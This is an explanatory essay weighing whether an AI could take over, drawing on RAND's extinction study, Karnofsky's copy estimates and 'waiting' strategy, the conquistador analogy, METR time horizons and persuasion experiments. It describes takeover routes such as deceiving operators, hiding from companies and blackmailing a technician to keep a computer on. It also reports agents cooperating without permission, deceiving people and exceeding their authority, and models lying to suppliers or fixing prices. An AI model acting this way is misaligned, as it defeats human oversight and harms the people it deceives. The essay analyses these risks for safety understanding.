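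The second premise is therefore weak for an AI that had to act today, but it gets stronger as the economy becomes more automated. No AI would have to persuade companies to automate, because they buy robots to save money.

### Knowing how to do something and being able to do it

Good laboratory workers rely partly on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. An experienced baker, for example, can tell by touch when dough is ready, which a beginner can't learn from the recipe alone. An AI that could only send instructions would depend on the skill of whoever carried them out.

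In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI advice makes up for lack of practice. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Neither group received any laboratory instruction except safety training.

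Only four people with AI and five without it completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and some results suggest one. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

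After seeing the results, the researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a lower chance of success with AI to more than double the chance.

AI models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, but using them didn't make novices competent in a laboratory. This was partly because the novices lacked practice, and partly because the models often gave them wrong information and recommended the wrong materials. These are failures of knowledge, so better models would presumably make fewer of them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows somebody's hands doing the work.

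An AI trying to take over could pay a professional laboratory, which already has the hands-on experience, instead of relying on novices. The trial is therefore better evidence about whether AI could make an unskilled person dangerous than about what an AI could do with skilled help.

In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members, a great deal of money, its own buildings and a leader who wanted to kill large numbers of people. Its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths. It also built a plant to make a nerve agent in huge quantities but never got it to work as planned. The group did make smaller amounts, and in March 1995 its members released some on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, which was far short of the harm the group had intended.

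Aum is a useful case because the motive was not in doubt and production still largely failed. The reason for the failure is less clear. The group was chaotic and secretive, and some of its scientists worked outside their specialities, so a better organised group might have done much more harm with the same resources. Jeff Alstott, one of the experts in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), says that the historical barriers to biological weapons have been information and knowledge. If he is right, a superhuman scientist would remove the obstacle that stopped Aum.

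Alstott's view is compatible with the trial's results. Trained people may lack only knowledge, while novices also lack practice. If so, an AI with access to trained people, or to equally skilled machines, would have a much easier time than one that had to explain everything to a beginner.

### Would people have time to respond?

The amount of help an AI needs affects how much warning people get. Every extra experiment takes time, and every extra supplier might ask what the order is for. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by imagining machines that are too small to see and strike everyone at once. If the AI had to go through several failed prototypes first, people would have months or years to notice.

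People might still fail to act. Someone who notices an odd order may not connect it with an AI, and a suspicious government may take a long time to agree on what to do. But an AI that expects people to investigate has to think about what they will look for and how they will react, which takes strategic as well as scientific ability. The less it can do secretly or quickly, the more strategic ability it needs.

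### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to come up with one. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

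RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. A disease could come much closer to killing everyone, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them. The researchers couldn't tell whether disease was a likely route to extinction, and didn't rule it out.

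Heating the climate was the case that came closest to refuting the RAND researchers' hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap so much more heat than carbon dioxide that enough of them would make the Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report calls this a true extinction threat but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

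Vermeer concludes that an AI would fail to wipe out humanity unless it had all of four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going once there were no people left to maintain it

RAND's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction includes persuasion, so if the list is right, technology alone is not enough. But the list comes from three scenarios, which the team chose because people already regard them as existential threats. A superhuman inventor might not use any of them. RAND's work is therefore good evidence about what an AI could do with technology people already understand, but much weaker evidence about technology nobody has thought of yet.

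Persuasion also serves two purposes on the list. One is to get physical work done, though robots might do this instead. In the disease scenario, as The Sociable quotes the report, the AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics". The other purpose is to avoid detection, and robots would help less with that, especially in the climate scenario, where the AI would have to conceal chemical production on an enormous scale.

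Vermeer has since become more dismissive of predictions that AI will kill everyone. In *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls them "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. The criticism is fair for the nanotechnology scenario, because nobody can check whether the first machine would work. However, a confident prediction that humanity will survive would also depend on assumptions about which tools the AI has. Vermeer is more cautious, and says it is not absurd to think that AI could one day kill us all.

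### Control is easier to win than extinction

Some people who worry about takeover have objected that extinction, the test RAND set, is the wrong one. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they intend to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. By contrast, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would not count as extinction, because Vermeer calculates that it would leave more than 800,000 survivors.

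The objection is a good one. An AI could disempower humanity without coming close to causing extinction, which is what RAND was looking for, and once in control it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction if it wanted to. It also wouldn't need everything on Vermeer's list. It wouldn't have to aim to kill everyone, and it could make people maintain the power stations and computers instead of learning to manage without human help.

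But ruling people takes more social skill than killing them. The Dutch surrendered because they believed more bombing would follow, and the Germans had an army ready to occupy the country. A threat influences people through communication, so it is a form of persuasion, even though it requires no charm. An AI that relied on threats would have to judge what people fear, convince them that obedience would keep them safe, and find someone or something to punish those who refused.

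The imaginary scientist bluffs badly and misreads negotiators, so it would be poor at all of this. It might do better with a plan that didn't require anyone to obey it, but that plan would need sufficiently powerful technology and some way to get that technology built.

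## Planning against opponents and coordinating

Even a plan that required nobody's obedience would have to work despite people who might try to stop it. Unlike the substances a chemist studies, people can change what they do once they learn of the plan. For example, a general who wins by attacking from the left can't rely on the same attack again, because the enemy will now be guarding that side.

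Strategy is also harder to practise than science. A chemist can repeat her experiment until she understands it, whereas a failed takeover attempt would alert people and change how they responded to the next. A strategist has to work out what opponents know and what they expect the strategist to do, and the opponents may lie about both.

How much intelligence helps depends on the contest. In rock-paper-scissors, a superintelligence would do no better than a child against an opponent who chooses completely at random. In chess, a much stronger player wins almost every time. People who disagree about whether an AI could outmanoeuvre humanity partly disagree about which of these games the real world resembles.

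### The case that AI's advantage is short-term

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence would help an AI much less with long-term strategy than with technical work. They expected AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but they didn't think this would make AI systems the leaders of companies or countries.

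Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a strategy to make a country richer over a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until the country has tried it. Taking over the world would also be a long-term goal, because it involves planning over a long time and accounting for a great many people.

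Barak and Edelman say that humans would lose control only if two hypotheses are both true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second, which they doubt, is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If the second is false, people could use AIs with short-term goals to design their defences, check their software and analyse their opponents' moves. An AI attempting a takeover would then have to beat people with these tools, which is much harder than beating people as they are today.

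To illustrate this, they imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. The all-AI firm has an overwhelming advantage only if its chief executive is much better at strategy than a person with excellent advice.

Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence would improve long-range predictions much, because the world is unpredictable. Weather forecasters with powerful computers can predict tomorrow's weather far better than a rule of thumb can, but for a particular day next year nobody can do much better than the average for the season. They think that economies and societies are similar, and that beyond a certain point the best available prediction is a simple one that people can make too.

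Barak and Edelman support this with data from the Swedish army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, roughly three standard deviations above average.

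Long-term planning may also be hard to train. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever leads to a reward. If the reward comes only at the end, a longer task gives the system more chances to make an irreversible mistake before it learns anything. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt will get through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't undo a bankruptcy and try again.

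### Would good advice be enough?

The argument about unpredictability is good against an AI that plans its whole path to power in advance, but weaker against one that adapts. A good sailor can't predict every gust of wind, but still beats a bad one by noticing changes sooner and responding better. An AI could likewise take over through a long series of sensible short-term decisions, without knowing what the world would look like in five years.

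One reader objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that beats people, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. That standard is too high, because a winning strategy is useful only if the AI can recognise it beforehand, and unpredictability makes that harder.

The Swedish data are weak evidence. Chief executives also need experience, contacts and patience, and boards don't always choose the best candidate. The sample included only humans, so we can infer little from it about a system that could read every document in the company overnight.

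The evidence from chess for the adviser model is mixed. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer contributes anything. Barak and Edelman mention this, but they think running a company differs from playing chess because elaborate sequences of moves and countermoves are much less useful in an unpredictable world. They also doubt that a board of directors would blindly follow an AI whose strategy nobody could explain.

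A more serious difficulty is that AI advisers would help people only if the advisers were loyal. In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one critic agreed that AI's advantage would probably be in short, well-defined tasks, but pointed out that people would then depend on AI to contain other AI. If many of these systems had the wrong aims, the ones defending people might join the ones they were supposed to contain. A later section considers what AI systems might want.

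One of the essay's authors replied that no single AI would have to do everything. Separate systems could propose a new feature for a website, write the code and test it, each with a simple measure of success. Training would reward the tester for finding faults and the programmer for leaving none. The critic also expected people to divide work this way, but partly because they couldn't trust any of the systems. The arrangement makes cheating harder as long as the programmer and the tester don't cooperate, so its safety depends on how well AI systems can coordinate with each other.

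Another reader questioned whether science is really short-term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, and at first it wasn't obvious that the idea would work. If the best scientists also need to pursue uncertain plans for years, an AI that replaced them would need more long-term ability than Barak and Edelman's account implies. But working patiently on a theorem takes a different skill from planning against an opponent who is trying to defeat the plan.

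### Why individual intelligence may not be enough

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a different objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace thinks human power comes mainly from societies, in which people share discoveries, build on them over generations and coordinate their work. Arguments about takeover often start instead from the idea that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent.

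She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. Bob can buy drinks from across the ocean, although he couldn't make the bottle, let alone the ship. He benefits from a great deal of intelligence, almost all of it other people's.

We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than any person to produce technology somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, worked on it. Grace concludes that a single system a little better than von Neumann might speed up such a project but couldn't replace it.

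There are exceptions. If adding more mathematicians doesn't help with problems that are too hard for the best ones, an AI slightly better than the best mathematician could solve problems that all of them together could not. Parts of mathematics may be like this, as the proofs described earlier suggest, but building a fleet of aircraft is not.

What an AI could do with its intelligence would also depend on its position in society. People become powerful partly because others employ them, pay them, listen to them and let them own things. An AI might have none of these advantages. Even if the imaginary scientist revolutionised medicine and sold its work, the money would normally go to its owner, and everyone could buy the technology it helped create.

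Grace doesn't think this makes AI safe. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating, in which case they might compete even more successfully than the usual argument implies. She also allows that AI systems could have an advantage over people with tools when a situation changes quickly. A person with a calculator can make a large financial decision about as well as someone who does the sums in their head, because a few seconds' delay hardly matters, but that delay might matter in a fast-moving conflict.

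Grace also compares AI systems with corporations. A large company can do things that no individual can, has goals that differ from everyone else's, and seeks power. By the usual argument for AI takeover, companies should have taken over the world. They may have failed to because they consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate or tell somebody what is going on. A company made of AI systems might not have that weakness, but the argument for takeover needs a reason to expect AI systems to work together more reliably than employees do.

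### Winning by numbers

If power comes from societies, enough AI systems might amount to a society themselves. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumed that each AI could do roughly what a skilled person can do through a computer, and no more. To set aside the question of motive, he also assumed that the AIs wanted to overthrow humanity and worked together.

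He then estimated how many there could be. Training a large AI system takes far more computing than running it for a short time, so a company that has just trained one has enough hardware to run many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates how much computing it would take to build an AI that transforms the world. He assumed that training would require 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy would perform 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

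Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or a little over 300 million years. The computing that produced one system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The result is very sensitive to the two assumptions, as the following calculations show. Only the top row uses Karnofsky's own figures.

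| Assumption | Calculations to train the system | Calculations a second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's estimate | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | About 320 million |
| Running a copy takes ten times as much | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | About 32 million |
| Training takes a thousand times less | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | About 320,000 |
| Both of these changes | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 |

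If human-level AI were much cheaper to train than Karnofsky assumed, its developer would start with far fewer copies. With 320,000, it would have the equivalent of a very large company, far short of a rival civilisation. But cheap training would also let more developers build such systems, and the total number of copies would grow as they bought more hardware. Karnofsky's figure could also be too low, because he says the central assumptions in Cotra's report would give more copies.

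If training took a year, the same machines could run about 320 million copies of the model at once, and if it took six months, they could run twice as many. The number would probably be lower, because chips tend to work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it is being trained. But a copy running continuously would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

The copies would not be equivalent to 300 million different people, because they would share the same knowledge and blind spots. If one misjudged a situation, the rest might do the same. Many projects also can't use unlimited labour. A hundred million chemists sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Karnofsky estimates how many AIs one company's hardware could run, but the hardware's owner would presumably have other work for it, so his estimate is a poor guide to how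 many would be free to plan a takeover.

He expects that people would run most of the AI copies, because running AI makes money. AI systems would spread through the economy, operating robots and perhaps weapons, and would earn enough to pay for more hardware. They would also research how to run more copies on the same chips.

People could respond by switching the computers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, and that the AIs would need somewhere to operate where nobody could shut them down. He suggests that they might recruit human allies to provide it, or hide what they were doing from the companies running them. The AIs would have to persuade people in the first case and deceive them in the second, so even an enormous population of AI scientists would need some social skills, which Karnofsky didn't include in his calculation.

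Critics also object that many companies and governments would have their own AI, which would create a balance of power. That would help if the systems stayed loyal to different people. But if they all prefer cooperating with each other to obeying their owners, Karnofsky argues, the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans, not on how many companies built them.

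### Cooperating, and waiting

In 2022 Karnofsky simply assumed that AIs would cooperate in a takeover, but in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he treated cooperation as the hard part. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating, especially between AIs at different companies. But he thought that people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded.

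He also suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to wait. It could be as helpful and honest as possible while people gave it more responsibility and made it more capable, until it was writing most of their software and they had learned to trust it. This would take very little strategic skill. It would also leave people with almost no evidence of the AI's intentions, because an AI that is waiting for an opportunity behaves just like one that is content to help.

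The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that companies keep replacing their models, so an AI that waited might never get its opportunity, and it couldn't be sure its successor would want the same things. Karnofsky agreed that this might create a deadline. He thought an AI in that position might try to influence how people trained its successors, or to reach an understanding with other AIs, so he wanted people to watch the training process especially closely.

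This makes the waiting strategy less convincing. It works well for AIs that already share a goal and trust each other, since the next model can carry on where the last one stopped. But an isolated AI has to take risks early, while it is still weak and people can correct it. Karnofsky wants people to add to this pressure by making faster progress on aligning AI systems with human aims.

He considered a biological attack one of the worst moves such an AI could make, because it would make people angry and alert without putting the AI in charge. That fits the earlier distinction between causing extinction and gaining control. He also warned that AIs won't always act rationally, so some might cause harm even when doing so didn't serve their plans.

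### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Karnofsky's argument starts with AIs that can match humanity in numbers, but small groups have also taken over vastly larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* uses three examples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

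Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, argues that an AI could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He describes conquest as largely diplomatic. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle, and people start to obey because they expect others to obey. On this account, the conqueror needs an advantage over each rival in turn, which is much easier than overpowering all of them at once.

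#### Weapons

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. They had steel swords and armour, horses, crossbows, a few cannon and some slow-loading guns. The Aztecs had no steel and had never seen a horse. In 1532 Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca. The Spaniards captured him and killed many of his mostly unarmed attendants without losing a man.

Before reading further on the subject, Kokotajlo predicted in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that he would rank armour as the conquistadors' most important technology, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave himself only a 20 per cent chance of getting the order exactly right. Some military historians think the gap in military technology was enormous, because Old World armies had been developing metal weapons for thousands of years. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards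 swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good, and that many Spaniards died in battle.

The Spaniards' technology clearly mattered, but it didn't make them invincible. In 1520 the Aztecs killed hundreds of Cortés's men and drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and he survived because he had somewhere to retreat to.

#### Allies and interpreters

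Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Spaniards at first, then allied with them. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had tens of thousands of local troops. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, his side said native allies made up 98 per cent of the army.

Cortés could negotiate with these allies only because he had interpreters. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck, spoke a Mayan language. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a defeated Mayan community had given to the Spaniards, spoke that language and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. At first every conversation passed through both of them. Malintzin later learned Spanish and could also explain local politics, which no Spaniard understood.

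In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar. Many of Huáscar's supporters, and peoples whom the Incas had conquered, sided with the Spaniards. Pizarro also had interpreters, young men he had taken from the coast on an earlier voyage. Even so, the conquest was slow. A new Inca ruler rebelled in 1536 and besieged the Spaniards in Cusco, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

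#### What historians dispute

Historians disagree most about disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a great many people, including the emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma. In Peru, an epidemic may have set off the civil war by killing the previous emperor, although historians aren't certain what he died of. In some accounts, disease is the main reason for the conquests.

Kokotajlo replies that disease doesn't explain Albuquerque's success, since people around the Indian Ocean already had immunity to the same illnesses. In Mexico, smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. These are good reasons to doubt that disease was sufficient, but it could still have been necessary in the Americas, because an empire that loses its ruler during a war is much easier to defeat. Albuquerque's case is also less dramatic than the other two, because he took ports from the sea with heavily armed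 ships and failed to capture Aden.

Historians also dispute whose conquest it was. Most early accounts are Spanish, and Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that they present the invasion as a just war and the local people as childlike. Matthew Restall and other modern historians emphasise that native states used the Spaniards against their own enemies. The Tlaxcalans saw themselves as having recruited a small band of foreigners to help them win an old war. Most historians now also reject the story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god.

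#### How far the comparison goes

The conquests are good evidence that an attacker need not start out stronger than everyone else. They also weaken Barak and Edelman's case, because Cortés did not have to predict events years ahead. He arrived knowing almost nothing about Mexico, made some bad mistakes and took advantage of opportunities as they came.

These examples also support Grace's view. The Spaniards' advantages over the Aztecs were the ships, steel and horses their society had provided and what they had learned from earlier Spanish conquests in the Caribbean, not greater intelligence. Troop numbers mattered too, as Karnofsky would expect, but the Spaniards relied on other people's armies for them.

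An AI that followed Cortés's example would therefore need to win over allies, which the imaginary scientist would be very bad at. It would also face people with AI advisers, whereas Atahualpa had nobody who could tell him how Spaniards usually treated emperors. Successful conquerors are also better known than those who failed. Kokotajlo estimates that between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

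### How well AI systems plan and cooperate

No experiment tests whether an AI could plan a takeover against people trying to stop it. The available evidence concerns narrower abilities, such as finishing a long task or running a small business.

#### Long tasks

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It later reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

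The horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, according to several estimates. If that continued from 16 hours, it would reach a month of full-time work in a little over a year, and a year of full-time work in about two and a half years. But METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks aren't long enough.

A 16-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The AI may finish them much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that it can be left alone for 16 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, have clear criteria for success and involve no opponent. The rise in the horizon is strong evidence against the view that AI would always lose track after an hour, and it makes the training problem that Barak and Edelman described look like a smaller obstacle than it did in 2022. However,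 in their terms these tasks still have short-term goals, because somebody can check the result at the end.

#### Forecasts

Forecasting is a more direct test of Barak and Edelman's view. In the summer of 2025, an AI from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which hundreds of people predict world events over the following months. That autumn, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language models it had tested were still less accurate than *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting events. It projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

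What happens after that will be more informative. If AI systems match the best people and then hardly improve, the remaining uncertainty is probably in the world itself, as Barak and Edelman believe. If the systems pull far ahead, even on questions about events several years away, strategy may be more like chess than they thought.

#### Games and businesses

In the board game Diplomacy, players plan their moves and negotiate private agreements, which they can then break. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game in an online league. In 2025 the media company Every had general-purpose language models play against each other, and OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving the other players. The game has fixed rules and a small map, and Every's contest had no human players, so neither result shows how an AI would do against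 a suspicious government.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude a more everyday task, managing a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but the shop lost money. Claude sold goods at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

Models have done better at running simulated businesses. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the shop, also runs a test in which a model manages an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a considerable improvement in less than a year. In a version with rival machines, it agreed with competitors to fix prices, and it also lied to suppliers. However, its instructions told it to do whatever it took to make money, and simulated suppliers may be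 easier to fool than real ones.

#### Unauthorised cooperation

The clearest evidence about coordination comes from an incident at OpenAI. In August 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 of the company's agents had cooperated without permission for several days, although they were supposed to be working separately (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

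This makes it hard to argue that AI systems can't organise themselves in large numbers unless somebody tells them to. But coordination is by far the easiest for agents that come from a single company and have similar tasks. The main obstacle Karnofsky identified was cooperation between AIs from different companies, which might have different goals and little reason to trust each other. The agents in the incident were also trying to succeed at the tests they had been given. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), published before the incident, found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete hard tasks. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

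## Persuading people

Even 1,200 agents working together run on computers that people own and can switch off. Unless AI systems already control everything they need, a takeover requires some people to help, or at least not interfere, which is partly why RAND put persuasion on its list. But an AI could get people to cooperate in several ways, and some of them depend much more on skill at arguing than others do.

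### Argument, deception, manipulation, payment and threats

The table lists five ways an AI could try to get a technician called Maria to leave a computer running over the weekend, against her company's rules.

| Method | What the AI might do | What it needs | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | Explain that the job on the machine will finish on Sunday and would be expensive to repeat | A good reason that is also true | Her manager has a better reason to switch the machine off |
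| Deception | Send a message that seems to come from her manager | A believable story | Maria phones the manager |
| Manipulation without lying | Ask late on Friday, when she is tired, and make refusing feel disloyal | Some knowledge of her moods and worries | She talks to a friend first |
| Payment | Offer her $5,000 | Money and a way to pay it | She wonders why anyone would pay so much |
| Threat | Say it will publish her private messages if she refuses | The messages | She goes to the police |

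*Deception* means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. It is a form of manipulation when an AI uses it to get Maria's help, but an AI can also deceive people it wants nothing from, for example by hiding what it is doing. Offers and threats are also forms of persuasion, but they depend mostly on having money or being able to do harm, so a blackmailer who really has the messages may succeed where a much better speaker fails.

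Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion test arguments, sometimes including false claims. They are weak evidence about bribery and blackmail, which ordinary criminals carry out without being especially articulate.

### Whom an AI would need, and for how long

An AI might need to persuade only a few key people, such as the staff who decide which computers it can use. It would have to change their behaviour a lot, because an engineer who feels slightly warmer towards the AI still won't hand over a password. But the change might need to last only five minutes if nobody can take back the access they gave it.

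An AI that needs many helpers can approach somebody else when one person refuses, but people who refuse may also report it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten agrees to help and one in a hundred tells the authorities. To find ten helpers, the AI would have to approach about 100 people, and the chance that at least one of those 100 reports it is 63 per cent. If half the people agreed, it would need to approach only about 20, and the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Being more persuasive would therefore help an AI stay hidden as well as find helpers.

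Changing the opinions of a whole country is different again, because a small average effect can matter. If a candidate leads an election by 51 per cent to 49, persuading two in every hundred voters to switch from that candidate to the other reverses the result. But the effect has to last until polling day, and the other side will be campaigning. Winning once wouldn't disempower anybody permanently, since voters can change their minds at the next election. An AI that ruled through public support would have to keep that support for years or find a way to stop needing it.

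### AI against debate champions

AI systems are now better than champion debaters at changing people's opinions in written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments supported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid participants recruited online.

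In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which provided a baseline for measuring how far the persuaders shifted people's ratings.

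The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average. All the human groups did worse, although some had much more preparation than others.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
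| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues themselves. They could win up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did against the AI. The AI was especially good at winning over people who disagreed with a proposal at first. Of these people, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans.

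The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written instead. The coached debaters wrote longer messages and used more facts, but they became only about one point more persuasive, which could have been chance. The AI still beat them by about four points.

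#### Why the AI won

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

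The number of checkable claims a group of persuaders made predicted its success better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors. They were about as likely to think a partner had lied or made things up when few of the partner's claims were false as when many were.

Many of the situations that matter for a takeover would limit how fast an AI could communicate. On the telephone, for example, an AI can't talk five times as fast as a person and still be understood, so it would probably lose much of this advantage. But being as persuasive as a coached champion would still be impressive, and a company could have thousands of copies making calls at once, whereas very few organisations can hire thousands of champion debaters.

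### Getting people to give money

People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether AI could persuade them to give away money. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or with an AI about something unrelated. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

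Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more. Claude was more than three times as effective. Much of the difference came from larger donations from people who would have given something anyway. The share of participants who gave at all was only six percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

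This is real behaviour, but giving up part of a small bonus one has just received is easier than taking money out of savings. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage, because someone whose job is talking to strangers could be much better in person than in a text chat.

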